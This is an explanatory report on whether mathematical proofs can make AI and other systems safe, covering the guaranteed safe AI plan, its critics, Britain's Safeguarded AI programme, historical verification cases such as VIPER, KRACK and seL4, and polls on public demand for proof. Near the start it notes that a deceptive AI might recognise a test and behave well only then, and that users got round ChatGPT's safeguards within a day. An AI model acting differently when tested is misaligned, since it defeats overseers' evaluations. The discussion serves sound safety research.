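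Stricter rules, such as "never connect to the internet" or "never spend more than £1,000 a night", can still make harm less likely. They are easy to state, and it is sometimes easy to prove that a system follows them, but they forbid a lot of useful behaviour along with the harmful kind. They also limit only what a system can do, so a system could obey all of them and still pursue the wrong goal.

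### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have a plan, called guaranteed safe AI, for using proofs on powerful AI. Its three parts correspond closely to the parts of a safety proof.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including how uncertain the modellers are. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and ideally the public would have a say in it. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. Because the AI's output must pass the verifier before it can affect the world, the AI itself can remain a black box.

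They argue for this by pointing to the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well during it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support a numerical estimate. If a car drives a million miles without an intervention, they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That conclusion is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure.

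Each part can be more or less rigorous. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges to a complete formal statement of everything people might want. Verifiers fall into eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for humans to read, and only the top three provide strong guarantees. A guarantee can be absolute, or it can be a proof that the chance of a certain harm stays below some number, but it is always relative to the world model.

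Eight months earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro, who are also among the 17, had made a much stronger claim in the subtitle of their paper, that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work.) They want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof that they obey agreed rules. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They expect AI to discover the methods, and verified conventional code to carry them out instead of neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

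By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" uses this theorem to argue that no other path will work. Because computers have finitely many states, the paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may well find it.

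This reasoning holds for a fully described finite machine, but it doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle. A system may be safe but have a safety proof too long for any computer to store, so nobody could show that it is safe. The theorem is also about a model of the machine, so "provably impossible" means impossible in the model. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about hardware and tamper detection, which would make the model more complete, but it would still be a model. Their argument comes closer to showing that only proof can guarantee safety, which is nearly true by definition, than to showing that every system without a guarantee will go wrong.

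### The critics and the replies

Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about models, not the world. His best example, which the reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes, is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not stop the lander's onboard software from running correctly, but no proof that the lander would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its starting conditions, and that any guarantees may hold only over short periods.

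The reply is that the guarantees are indeed about a model, but a model can be inexact without being wrong. For example, it can specify only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting an exact value. A model that allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. Any safety property that holds throughout such a model also holds in the world.

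The braking example shows both the strength and the drawback of this answer. The original proof relied on the assumption that the car brakes at exactly 8 m/s². A more careful engineer assumes only a minimum braking rate and calculates how fast the car may go.

| Minimum braking assumed | Stopping distance at 20 m/s | Top speed that guarantees stopping within 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry road) | 29 m | 20.3 m/s (73 km/h) |
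| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 54 m | 14.7 m/s (53 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 204 m | 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |

A car that never exceeds 53 km/h can stop in the rain, so its engineer doesn't have to predict the weather. But to cover ice as well, the car has to stay at 27 km/h, even in July. A guarantee that requires too much caution becomes useless, and critics expect this to happen for the systems that matter most. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The same discussion includes a challenge to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology, since the plan's advocates want it to cover AI that could exploit people's minds.

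A partial remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when one of them fails. The car could measure its tyres' grip and slow down when the road gets wet. The commenter who wrote "risible" likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do, and the monitor checks them. A harder problem is that the monitor may detect a failure too late. If the car detects the wet road only when it brakes for an obstacle 30 metres away, no backup controller can stop it in time.

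The two sides also disagree about what the plan promises. Dickson thinks its advocates promise failure rates of effectively zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on the British programme, replied that the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate and that the specification can include probabilities of harm. Martínez Suñé is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson's reading fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write about AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

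DNA synthesis is a good test of how much proponents and critics actually disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify, for a given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, replying to Dickson, wrote that physicists already have a complete formal theory of the fundamental laws behind everyday experience. But as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out, nobody can use that theory to determine whether a molecule is toxic without knowing a great deal about human cells. The critics have the stronger case on the general version of the task.

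However, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine would miss anything new, but it wouldn't need a theory of disease, and the critics' objections mostly wouldn't apply. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which specification people have in mind.

They also disagree about how accurate a world model can be. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for a safety proof. But such a proof has to cover every plan that could do harm, using a model that people can trust, whereas a dangerous AI needs to find only one plan that works.

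### Where the UK's Safeguarded AI programme stands

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million to test the idea. Dalrymple led the programme when it began in 2024. According to Ammann, it originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

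The programme has since narrowed its first applications and broadened its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Ammann writes that £18 million moved to the tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

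ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, although first-round projects will run to completion. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to rapid progress, which it says had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally powerful model without one.

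The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects, and should finish at the end of 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the funding call, describes funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team to build production-grade software components with security properties that the team can verify. Ammann's later ambitions still include energy grids and medical devices.

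ARIA has moved towards the work that Dickson's objections affect least, though it doesn't cite the critics' objections among its reasons. In this work, a model of a program can be very close to the program itself, and a requirement such as "no one gets in without a valid key" is fairly easy to specify. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could block some attacks by AI systems, and its proof would hold even if no one had verified those systems.

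## How have earlier claims of proven safety held up?

Proofs about computer systems have mostly held up for exactly what they covered. Problems have usually come from an assumption that failed or a harm that the specification left out. Sometimes people also announced a proof before anyone had finished it. Most of the cases below don't involve AI, because researchers have proved little about how AI systems behave.

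### VIPER, a chip sold as proven

In the 1980s three researchers at a British defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems in which a fault could kill people. Engineers can't test every combination of inputs and internal states, even in a simple chip, so the team set out to prove the design correct. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, explains that a direct proof was out of reach with the methods of the time. The team instead planned a chain of proofs linking four descriptions of the chip, from the most abstract to the most detailed:

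- A: the top-level specification, which lays down what each instruction should do
- B: the "major-state machine", which adds the steps for carrying out an instruction
- C: the block model, which shows the main components and what each one should do
- D: the logic gates, in enough detail to control the equipment that makes the chip

At the end of 1986, the team behind the VIPER microprocessor wrote that it had proved mathematically that the chip's gates conform to the specification, although the same paper showed that part of the proof was unfinished. The marketing omitted that qualification. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) quotes a 1988 advertisement for VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The technical press repeated the claim.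 In April 1988, a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

Meanwhile Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, was checking the proofs by computer. John Cullyer, who led the VIPER team, had taken three weeks to link descriptions A and B by hand. Cohn's version took six months and more than a million steps, and it exposed mistakes in B. For example, B tested whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one just fetched. Cullyer's hand proof had therefore reached a false conclusion. The chips didn't have this fault, because B existed only for the proof.

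The other links were weaker.

| Link | What supported it |
|---|---|
| A to B | A complete proof, checked by computer |
| A to C | A partial proof of more than 7 million steps, which Cohn stopped in 1988 |
| C to D | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns, which nobody had proved to cover every case |

The simulations treated some inputs as "unknown", so one run could cover several cases. This works badly for arithmetic, because checking the final carry when adding two $n$-bit numbers still takes on the order of $2^{n+2}$ runs, which is 64 for 4-bit numbers and about 17 billion for 32-bit ones. The team therefore simulated VIPER's 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments to show that the slices worked together.

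The specification also left out what happens when someone resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond, though stopping safely in such cases was one of VIPER's selling points. It didn't mention negative numbers either, so even with a complete chain of proofs, a programmer couldn't have used it to prove that VIPER adds 5 and −3 correctly.

NASA commissioned a review from Brock and Hunt, who concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Their firm was developing its own verified processor, so they had some interest in that verdict. But Cullyer had written "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of their draft, and his colleague John Kershaw accepted in a foreword that nobody could strictly claim a "proof" of any physical device. Brock and Hunt also admired the work and thought the team had specified the chip more thoroughly than ordinary engineers would.

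Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought licences to sell VIPER tools, sued the Ministry of Defence in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. VIPER had sold poorly, partly because it was too simple and slow for many uses. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

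People who work on software did argue about it. In the strict sense, every line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed mechanical rule. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics would then be unproven, and that the looser arguments mathematicians accept from each other should be good enough for engineers. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. There was one, but it doesn't rescue the advertisement. A mathematician who allows informal steps still wants to know that an argument covers every case, and in 1988 nobody had shown that for VIPER's gates. (The team repeated most of the gate-level work with a better method in August 1989.)

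In May 1991 another minister told Parliament that no errors had come to light in VIPER's design and called it the best processor available for safety-critical work. He added that the ministry wasn't using it in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991). MacKenzie reports that one defence project had adopted VIPER by then, though it may not have been in service yet. The public claim about VIPER was wrong because it described a planned proof as a finished one, although no fault in the chip itself was known.

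### Two correct proofs and a broken Wi-Fi standard

A proof can also be complete and correct yet still leave people exposed. In October 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how an attack known as KRACK could read supposedly encrypted traffic on WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks.

In WPA2, a phone and an access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key, which they then use to encrypt their data. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, researchers had formally proved both the handshake and the encryption secure. The 2005 handshake proof shows that the key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with messages. According to the cryptography post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), this proof seems to be correct. Other proofs show that the encryption is secure as long as packet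 numbers, or nonces, never repeat under the same key.

The KRACK attack makes a phone reuse packet numbers. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message of the handshake. If the access point gets no reply, it sends that message again, as it should, since radio messages often get lost. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the phone install the same key again and restart its packet numbers.

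WPA2 turns a message $m$ into an encrypted message $c = m \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ combines the two bit by bit and $k$ is a mask computed from the key and the packet number. If two messages share a packet number, they also share a mask, and

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

The mask has cancelled out, so an attacker who can guess the first message, perhaps because it is a routine request that every phone sends, can work out the second without learning the key.

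Vanhoef points out that none of this contradicts what researchers had proved, because the key does stay secret. But the model of the handshake didn't include when a phone installs the key, and the encryption proofs assumed that nobody would reuse a packet number. Each proof was correct, but nobody had proved that the two parts were safe together. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* is fairly careful to say that "portions" of the protocol had been verified. People who had heard only that WPA2 was proven secure would have had no reason to ask which parts the proofs covered.

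About 31% of Android devices were even more vulnerable. The Wi-Fi standard suggests erasing parts of the key from memory once a device has installed it. When the software on these devices reinstalled the key, it used the erased one, which was all zeros, so an attacker didn't have to guess it.

Engineers could fix KRACK with a software update that stops devices from installing a key twice. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK and the first argument that the repaired protocol meets its security claims. Formal analysis has also exposed weaknesses in WPA3, the successor to WPA2. *What a Mesh* (2026) describes an analysis that found previously unknown flaws in the standard itself, about eight years after devices began using it in 2018.

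### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

KRACK is a single failure, and people remember it because it was dramatic. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for failures more systematically. It examined three research prototypes that spread data over several computers and keep the copies consistent. All three had computer-checked proofs. *IronFleet*, by the developers of one of the prototypes (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues), described their method as a way to build "practical and provably correct" systems.

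Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and by testing it under awkward conditions, such as lost or duplicated messages.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepted every program as correct when the prover crashed |
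| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | – |

The most worrying bug was in NuBuild, the program IronFleet used to run the verifier and read its output. When the prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary, which listed no errors, and then a message that the prover had crashed. NuBuild read only the summary. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because someone had packaged it with incompatible libraries. A program containing an obviously false statement could therefore have passed verification without the developer seeing any warning. The core of the prover, which does the logical reasoning, was not at fault.

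To demonstrate one of the specification bugs, the team changed seven lines of IronFleet's code so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. A bank's system with this flaw could provably meet its specification and still take a payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this limit and didn't consider it a bug, since their specification had never promised otherwise. Both sides have a point, and their disagreement shows how easily the developers and users of a proven system can have different ideas of what was proved.

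The absence of protocol bugs in the table matters as much as the 16 bugs that were found. The protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, specifically including protocol bugs. In four widely used systems without such proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have eliminated a kind of bug that is common in other software.

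Most of the bugs were also easy to catch once someone knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues wrote automated tests for the places where verified code meets unverified code, and the tests detected 13 of the 16.

### Three proofs that have held up well

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes considerable disagreement over whether such proofs are practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. Three of the best-known successes show what a proof can achieve when people can afford one.

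The first is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof and its tools took about 20 person-years to develop, and in the process the team found more than 100 defects in code that had already been tested.

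The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the proof still depends on the hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they shouldn't have been able to access. No proof about seL4's code could prevent that, so the developers had to add a countermeasure. The proof also didn't rule out timing attacks, in which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take.

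CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the source program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler must be wrong.

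Over three years Csmith exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, and every compiler the team tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code. CompCert's errors came from parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the first stage of reading the program. After Leroy's team fixed those, the testers found no more wrong code from CompCert in about six years of computing time. This is unusually good evidence, because the testers were independent and were trying to break CompCert. But CompCert also faithfully translates a program's mistakes, so it can't make a badly written program safe.

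The third success is the safety-critical software for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened with driverless trains in October 1998. Engineers at Matra Transport developed the software using a technique called the B method. They started from an abstract specification and turned it into code in small stages, proving at each stage that the more detailed version still met the requirements of the one before. This took nearly 28,000 proofs, many of which a computer found automatically. Matra's engineers reported that neither later testing nor early operation revealed any bugs in the proved software, even though they had skipped the usual tests of individual components.

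That report comes from the company that built the system, but a serious fault on a busy metro line would have been hard to hide. The proof did not cover the hardware, the software that wasn't safety-critical, or whether the requirements were right. If an engineer had given the wrong position for a platform, the software could have reliably stopped trains in the wrong place.

### A calculated risk that people heard as a promise

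The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is one of the best-known attempts to reassure the public with mathematics, though it contained no proof. A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. It broke each possible accident into steps, such as a pipe bursting and the emergency cooling then failing, and multiplied the chances of the steps. Its central estimate was one core meltdown per reactor in about 20,000 years. A summary for a wider audience compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

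Multiplying chances in this way is risky when one cause can trigger several failures. Suppose that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and that the cooling fails on one such occasion in 100, which gives one meltdown in 100,000 years. If bad maintenance can damage both, the cooling might fail on one such occasion in 10, and meltdowns become ten times as likely. (The numbers are invented.)

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also thought the summary described the study poorly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, and that March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

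By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time. The accident is evidence against the estimate, though one accident can't refute it. The study had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes were important dangers, and both played a part in the accident. The full study gave engineers a useful guide to what might go wrong, but the comparison with meteorites gave the public a reason to stop worrying. The study's stated uncertainty and public wording were more clearly flawed than its method.

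### Mobileye's formula for blameless driving

Mobileye's formal model from 2017, which is meant to stop a self-driving car from causing accidents, makes its assumptions unusually easy to see. Its rule for following another car gives a minimum safe distance of

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The rule assumes the worst, so the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ until it reacts and then brakes only at $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as $b_f$. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

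Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 4 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 metres and the safe distance rises to 45. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car is on a dry patch, the safe distance is 206 metres. The formula is right in all three cases, but a car that assumes the first set of numbers in either of the other two can crash and be to blame.

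Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk made this kind of criticism in 2019, in a paper with Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye. They pointed out that slopes, curves and the grip of the road change how quickly a car can stop, and that a car can't know these things exactly, or how well the car in front brakes. Assuming very cautious values for them would make the guarantee more reliable, but would also leave gaps so long that other drivers would keep pulling into them.

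Mobileye's researchers had written that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in by others can't always avoid a crash. They proposed a definition of careful driving that regulators could adopt, which is useful because people can debate each number in it. The 2017 announcement went further by promising to "prove safety".

### "Provable" AI products

Companies now make similar claims for AI products. In August 2025, Amazon's cloud business released a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's written policy, such as rules on refunds. In its announcement, Amazon advertised mathematical verification and up to 99% accuracy.

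Amazon's technical documentation describes a narrower guarantee. A language model first translates the policy and the chatbot's answer into logic, and software then checks mathematically whether the two agree. Only the second step is mathematically guaranteed. If the language model misreads "within 30 days of delivery" as "within 30 days of purchase", the software will check the answer against the wrong rule. The documentation also warns that the feature ignores parts of an answer that the policy doesn't cover and doesn't protect against malicious instructions hidden in a user's text.

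The 99% figure must describe how well the whole process worked in tests, including the translation, since a valid proof can't be 99% accurate. The claim therefore rests on tests as well as mathematics. If the error rate is 1%, a service that checks 10,000 answers a day would get about 100 wrong. That may still be a big improvement on an unchecked chatbot, and Amazon deserves some credit for publishing the limits.

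Without a proof to look at, nobody outside Kodamai can make the same comparison for its "provably correct" agents. IronFleet used the same two words, but its developers also published their code, specification and proofs, so Fonseca and colleagues could find the mistakes. A company that publishes nothing may have a cleaner record only because nobody can check its work.

### What the cases can and can't support

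Critics of finished proofs generally found gaps around the theorem rather than mistakes in it. The gaps were in the hardware beneath seL4, in the code at the edges of the distributed systems, and between the two halves of WPA2. The exception is Cullyer's hand proof for VIPER, in which a computer check found a mistake. KRACK therefore doesn't show that proofs are worthless, because the flaw it exploited lay outside what had been proved. seL4 is also weak support for calling a chatbot "proven", because it is small, has a precise specification, and was designed with proof in mind, while large language models have none of these advantages.

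The public claims were often stronger than the technical documents supported, as with VIPER's advertisement, the meteorite comparison and the headlines about Mobileye. In each of these cases, the documents already contained much of what critics later said, so it is worth checking the original document for its assumptions before relying on an announcement.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often claims of proven safety fail, because the cases are famous, and systems tend to become famous by failing badly or by succeeding against expectations. A verified controller that has worked without incident in a factory for 20 years would not be among them, and neither would a "proven" product that failed without anyone publishing the reason. Even the count of 16 bugs depends on where Fonseca and colleagues looked, and they warn that they may have missed bugs in components they studied less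 closely. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to list every product sold as proven in a given year, before knowing how each turned out, and follow them all for a decade or so.

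## Does a proof persuade people who cannot check it?

There is little direct evidence on whether a mathematical proof makes non-specialists believe that an AI system is safe. None of the polls and experiments below showed people a claim that an AI system had been formally verified and then measured whether they believed it. The nearest evidence comes from polls that use the word "proven", experiments on how people read mathematics, and surveys about self-driving cars.

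### What people mean when they ask for proof

In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that nobody should develop "superhuman" AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns on AI and organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The statement would lift the ban once there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support, and does not require a proof.

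The 64% combines two opinions. The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so presumably no proof would satisfy them. That leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once someone had shown it to be safe.

It isn't clear what would count as showing this, because the published accounts describe the same answer in three ways. The institute writes "proven safe and controllable" in one place and "scientific agreement" in another, while Bryson Gillette writes of "confirming" that people can control the technology and make it safe. These are different standards. Scientists agree that smoking causes cancer, for example, without having a mathematical proof of it.

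In a separate question, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. About 73% supported regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment", so at least a third supported both. Drug regulators rely on trials in patients, not on theorems, so many respondents probably took proof to mean evidence from testing.

The people least able to check a proof may be among the keenest to ask for one. The pause was the second most popular approach among people who said they knew nothing about AI, but it wasn't in the top three among college graduates or those who scored best on a quiz about what AI can do. However, these rankings don't show how much support the pause had in each group. The best scorers were the most cautious about superhuman AI, with 72% wanting it either never or only once it is confirmed to be safe, compared with 49% of the worst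 scorers.

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered Americans four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said they should stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down. Fewer people chose to stop than supported a pause in the institute's survey, even though evaluating safety is a weaker condition than proving it, since an evaluator may conclude that a system is dangerous. This may be because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose only one option, while people in the institute's survey could support a pause along with other options. Quinnipiac's 30% is close to the 34% who would accept superhuman AI once someone had shown it to be safe, although that question was also different.

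Support for a ban on more powerful AI can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban under which companies could build such systems only after more research "to prove that these systems would be safe" (*AI Toplines*, 2026). When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the alternative.

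So at least 42% of voters chose the ban in one question but not in the other. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. That seems right, and support for the proof probably has the same explanation. But each option was a package, so some voters may have wanted a proof and disliked the ban that came with it. The respondents also came from opt-in web panels, though that is unlikely to explain a 42-point swing within one sample.

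A simpler question about proof got even more support. In the Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which Demand Progress published, 76% of adults said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them, 12% said no, and 12% were unsure. The question did not include an alternative or any drawback of requiring proof.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that there should be a "guaranteed 'off switch'" for the most powerful AI systems and 6% disagreed, making this the most popular demand for certainty. "Guaranteed" is closer than "evaluated" to what a mathematical proof offers. But few people would object to a guarantee with no drawbacks, and the question didn't specify how the switch would work or who would guarantee it.

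None of these polls shows that the public wants mathematical proof, since respondents may have had test results in mind. To find out what respondents mean, a pollster could randomly split a sample into three groups and ask one about AI that companies have "tested", another about AI they have "proven safe", and the third about AI they have "mathematically proven safe". If the last two groups gave similar answers, the word "mathematically" would add little to the appeal of "proven".

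### An equation that meant nothing

Mathematics can make research look better to people who don't understand it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected his new colleagues were too impressed by equations.

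Each participant read summaries of two real, well-regarded papers. One was about how islanders in the Torres Strait share food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. It announced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave the equation

$$T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f.$$

The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols referred to nothing in either summary. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The table shows how many more points they gave, on average, to the summary with the equation.

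| Field of degree | Participants | Extra points for the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is real but small, probably between 2 and 8 points on a 100-point scale for people like these. The differences between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, so the 95% margin of error on the average difference is $1.96 \times 21/\sqrt{200}$, or about 2.9 points. The figure of 13.9 is much less certain because it comes from only 31 people.

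The effect was no weaker among people who had read more than 100 research reports than among those who had read between 10 and 100. The field of their degree mattered more. Eriksson suggests that this is because people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation, but he didn't test that explanation, and people who study physics may differ from people who study education in other ways.

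Eriksson asked people about the quality of research, not whether its conclusions were true, so the result doesn't show that an equation makes the public believe a safety claim. The extra sentence also said that the researchers had developed a model, so readers might reasonably have given them credit for more work. Those researchers were anonymous academics with nothing to sell, and a reader who sees an equation in an AI company's press release has more reason to wonder why it is there.

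A better-known study seemed to show a similar effect in advertising. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that trivial graphs and formulas made people believe more strongly that a drug worked. The formula was chemical, so even if the result is correct, it concerns the look of science rather than mathematics in particular.

The finding about graphs hasn't replicated well. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms. In one replication, some participants read about the drug in words and numbers, and the others saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists the outcome as "failed".

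Dragicevic and Jansen considered a less worrying explanation for the original result, which is that a chart helps people judge how well the drug works. If so, people are right to believe more strongly in an effective drug after seeing the chart. This explanation doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof of a program's correctness is usually hard to read, unlike a chart that shows two numbers side by side. The replications were also about charts, so they neither confirm nor refute Eriksson's result.

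### A famous name on a mathematical argument

People who can check a proof don't seem to care much who wrote it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos showed mathematical arguments to 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates studying mathematics. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the name of each argument's source. Everyone rated how far the argument persuaded them, from 0% to 100%.

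One informal argument gave reasons for thinking that a million sevens appear in a row somewhere in the digits of π, which nobody has proved. Readers who knew that it came from Timothy Gowers, a prominent Cambridge mathematician, rated it about 8 points more persuasive. Another argument relied on a picture, and mathematicians rated it 17 points higher when they knew that J. E. Littlewood had written it, but his name made no detectable difference to students' ratings. Many students commented that a picture isn't a proof, as their lecturers had taught them.

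The third argument was a formal proof from a textbook. Both groups found it about 80% persuasive, and naming the textbook made no detectable difference. Because a textbook isn't a famous person, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran a second experiment with 71 American mathematicians and a harder proof by the famous mathematician George Pólya. His name made no detectable difference either, but the names on the two informal arguments still did. A third experiment, with 214 mathematicians and clearer instructions, gave much the same results, though the difference for the textbook proof came close to statistical significance.

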